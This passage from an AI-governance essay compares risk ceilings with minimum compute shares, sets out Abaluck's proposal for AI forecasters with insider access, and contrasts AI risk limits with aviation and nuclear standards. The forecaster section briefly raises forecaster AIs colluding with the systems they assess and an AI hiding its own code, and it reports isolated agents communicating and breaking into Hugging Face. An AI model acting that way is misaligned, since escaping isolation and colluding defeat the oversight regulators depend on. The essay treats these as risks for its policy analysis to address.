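The lab has 30 months, including the permitted one-year delay. But if safety research is half as productive as assumed, the minimum time needed doubles to about 34 months, and no policy can meet both the deadline and the risk ceiling.

A feasible policy also has to leave some computing power for development. In the one Gan proposes, the lab spends the first year entirely on safety research. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow the original development path, a year late, with 12.5 percent of its computing power instead of 50 percent. It puts all the rest into safety. This keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At exactly 69 percent, the total chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. (The 75 percent is for the assumed productivity. If safety research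 were less productive, full speed would be more dangerous still.)

The policy reduces the value that customers receive from AI services over five years by 13 percent. Customers get nothing for the first 30 months, and the five-year loss is this small only because the services grow so quickly afterwards. It is hard to see how an AI company could survive two and a half years without revenue. If the government could be sure that safety research is as productive as assumed, a milder version with seven and a half months of preparation would be enough. It would reduce the value by 4 percent over five years and by about half over the first two, and would also leave an 8 percent risk.

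All these results depend on inputs that nobody has measured. The 75 percent, the 40 percent, the 18 months and the one-year lead are the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan chose most of the other inputs for illustration. If the full-speed stretch lasts 36 months instead of 18, the five-year cost rises from 13 to 43 percent. If only half of what researchers learn carries over to the strongest models, the policy fails even at the assumed productivity. The most important unknown is how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard.

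The model is more useful as a warning that a ceiling on the monthly hazard may not limit the total risk. A lab that stayed at a ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months could reach a total risk of 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed. A ceiling can even raise the total risk substantially. Suppose safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, and full speed still carries a 75 percent risk. A lab that slows down just enough to stay within the ceiling then falls 52 months behind, and its total risk rises to 95 percent because the lower hazard lasts so much longer. Gan notes that a budget for the cumulative hazard would limit the total directly. For a 40 percent risk, that budget would be 0.511, however long the companies took to use it up.

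Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety fix the dates of development and leave the risk uncertain, whereas a ceiling fixes the monthly risk and leaves the dates uncertain. Gan compares the two in ten versions of the model, each with different assumptions about safety research or about whether the danger continues after the most capable model arrives. In every version, minimum shares reduce the total risk, by between 15 and 71 percentage points. The ceiling's effect ranges from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise. Since no government knows how well safety research works, this is a good argument for starting with minimum shares. They raise the risk only if safety research achieves almost nothing, and then by about 5 points, because each dangerous model stays in use for longer.

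### AI forecasters as a tripwire

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes giving much of the assessors' work to AIs. A government agency or its contractor would run several forecasting models that could read every leading company's code, training runs and research notes. The models would estimate the chance of particular disasters within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company carried on as planned. If the estimates passed a set level, the company would have to stop developing frontier models while people audited it. It could restart once the forecast risk of doing so had fallen for a fixed period.

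The AIs could update their estimates far more often than a panel of people could. They could also warn that a model might be dangerous before a test had shown that it was. Abaluck thinks that waiting for that evidence may mean acting too late.

Each forecast would be as precise as a betting-market contract. In Abaluck's example, OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The question is whether an AI-assisted biological incident will kill at least a million people by June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause.

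The "if" is essential because without it, the forecasters would have to guess whether the regulator would step in. If they expected a pause, they would forecast a low risk, and that forecast would then prevent the pause. The drawback is that when a pause happens, nobody finds out whether the forecast that caused it was right.

Abaluck wants the AIs to do well against human forecasters first, on events that happen often enough to score. These include when a company will release its next major model, how an unreleased model will do on a benchmark, and how much one AI can speed up the training of another. Anthropic reported that in a small test of this kind of speedup, Claude Mythos Preview made training about 52 times faster, compared with 4 times for a skilled person. In June 2026, Abaluck found that the best AIs forecast about as well as the median member of the public and worse than superforecasters.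 More recent comparisons put them roughly level with superforecasters.

Some of these tests would be too easy. An AI that has read a company's release schedule will predict release dates better than outsiders, even if it has no forecasting skill. The tests of intermediate dangers are better, though like other short-range questions they are weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare catastrophes.

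Companies would also have a strong reason to hide information from the forecasters. Abaluck proposes audits of what the forecasters receive, and penalties for concealment up to criminal charges and the loss of permission to train models. An AI that hides its own code is harder to deter, and he doubts that anyone can entirely prevent this, so he would have the forecasters allow for it in their estimates. The forecasters might also collude with the AIs they are judging, so he would use forecasting models of different origins and not tell the companies which ones.

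To protect trade secrets, the forecasters would run on secure computers with no outside connection, and only probabilities and sealed explanations would leave those computers. A month after Abaluck proposed this, OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents found a way to communicate and broke into Hugging Face. The isolation the plan requires may therefore be hard to guarantee.

Abaluck does not set a level for the tripwire, but says that a risk of extinction above 10 percent within a year would demand immediate action. The AI Futures Project's ceiling of 1 percent a month amounts to about 11 percent a year for one company, or 30 percent for three. The three companies could therefore comply with the ceiling in a year that Abaluck would treat as an emergency, although the ceiling also covers a permanent loss of control in which people survive.

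He suggests combining the various risks by a rule chosen in advance, such as taking the largest. Taking the largest would miss some dangerous cases. Three independent risks of 4 percent combine to 11.5 percent, but none of them would set off a tripwire at 5 percent.

A list of precisely defined disasters will also leave some out. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* makes this objection to plans that rely on warning signs, arguing that developers don't know the limits of what they are working with, so any list they draw up could be fatally incomplete. Human assessors can at least raise their estimate to account for dangers nobody has thought of, though they would have little to base the increase on.

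### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

The AI Futures Project admits that its ceiling of one percent a month is far too high by aviation standards, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. One percent a month is about 1 in 73,000 an hour, or 14,000 times as high, and an AI catastrophe would be far worse than a plane crash.

The table compares several limits on a yearly basis. The yearly figure for aviation assumes an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year.

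| Limit | Event | As stated | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | 0.01% |
| French nuclear power | Reactor failure | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | 0.001% |
| US nuclear power | Large release of radioactivity | 1 in a million per reactor-year | 0.0001% |
| US aviation | A given type of failure that kills two or more people | 1 in a billion per flight hour | 0.0003% |
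| AI Futures Project's example | Extinction or permanent loss of human control | 1 in 100 per company-month | 11% |

The nuclear figures come from *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, in which Behrens and Özcan compare AI with four other industries. A country with 100 reactors, each exactly at the US limit for core damage risk, should expect about one core damage accident a century.

Engineers can estimate risks this small because they have records of how often parts fail, such as when a pump doesn't start or a valve sticks. They combine these failure rates in a model of how an accident could unfold, and many regulators require operators to update that model whenever the plant changes. A new AI model has no such record, and nobody has a list of its parts that could fail.

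Aviation's limit also started from real accidents, while the ceiling for AI has no measured starting point. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that if aircraft systems caused a tenth of accidents, they caused about four in every 10 million flying hours. Regulators set a target of less than one in the same number of hours. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 types of failure that could cause a fatal accident, so each type is allowed a hundredth of the target, or one accident in a billion flying hours.

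Even with all these data, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, doesn't rely on probabilities alone. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) calls the probabilities guidelines and says a purely numerical analysis is generally not enough for catastrophic failures. It also says that no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is supposed to be. An AI regulator could similarly forbid companies to depend on any one safeguard, and it wouldn't have to get agreement on a probability first.

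The FAA also exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from its probability rule, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to work out the probabilities. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. By the same reasoning, a government that can't estimate the risk from an AI company should require specific safeguards.

British nuclear regulators put less weight on fixed limits than the French or Americans do. According to Behrens and Özcan, each operator must show that it has reduced the risk until any further reduction would cost far too much for the benefit. The operator shows this in a safety case, a structured argument that lists the hazards and explains why the plant is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that AI companies write them too, partly because writing out the argument helps expose its weaknesses. A regulator can reject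 a bad argument even if nobody can say whether the risk is 0.1 or 1 percent.

Regulators were slow to set numerical limits on risk. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission made the recommendations that led to the US nuclear safety goals. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published an action plan in 1980, proposed goals in 1982 and issued the final version in August 1986. In *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, Travers (2001) reminded the agency's commissioners that the goals were a policy statement, not a regulation, though they influenced later rules. Behrens and Özcan find that several dangerous industries got their limits surprisingly late, often after an accident. The US introduced safety guidelines for federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam collapsed.

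### Why a ceiling still needs a date

If an AI regulator started today and took as long as the NRC did after Three Mile Island, it would finish setting a risk ceiling in 2033. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for Automated Coder range from 2027 to 2030, and the group is confident that strict limits should be in force by about then. Anyone who wants a risk ceiling therefore has to ask by what date it must be ready.

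Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports on a July statement in which staff at the leading companies said that the world lacks the tools to slow AI development deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build these tools, but they didn't ask any company to slow down now. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist.

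The AI Futures Project thinks the government could order a pause today with hardly any preparation, but that a risk ceiling would take longer to set up. Someone has to choose and vet the assessors, decide what information they can access, and get companies to report safety incidents and how they divide their computing power. An international agreement would also need equipment to monitor datacenters in other countries. The group suggests a trial in which companies spend 5 to 20 percent of their computing power on published safety research, to learn how to enforce such a rule before much depends on it.

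*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) sets the deadline for safeguards by capability rather than by calendar date. They should be ready by the time AI agents can do strong research and engineering on their own. This deadline moves with the technology, so it stays correct even if forecasts are wrong. But an agency that needs two years to prepare has to start two years before the capability arrives, and it needs a forecast to know when that is.

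The forecast has to include more than a median. Under the three forecasts with a five-year median, the chance that AGI arrives before a two-year program is finished is 24 percent with a constant hazard, 4 percent with a rising one and 29 percent with a falling one. An agency that wanted at least a 90 percent chance of being ready could choose a two-year program only under the forecast with a rising hazard.

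Waiting for proof that the capability has arrived is also risky. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached the Automated Coder milestone, it may have passed more dangerous ones, or the government may have changed its mind about acting. The group's members still disagree about whether to impose strict limits today. Some think limits would clearly help, while others expect them to make little difference or help only slightly.

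A government can also choose a date instead of forecasting one. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, not a prediction, the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that the delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence brings. A columnist at Semafor thought the plan read a bit like a fairy tale, because world leaders would have to set aside politics and self-interest. Even if they did, reaching 2040 wouldn't by itself make superintelligence safe, so they would still need to test the risk before going ahead.

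Within one country, a law could set a date for the assessors to start work and require minimum shares of computing power until they do. If they were late, the minimums would stay in force, which would give companies a reason to help them get started.
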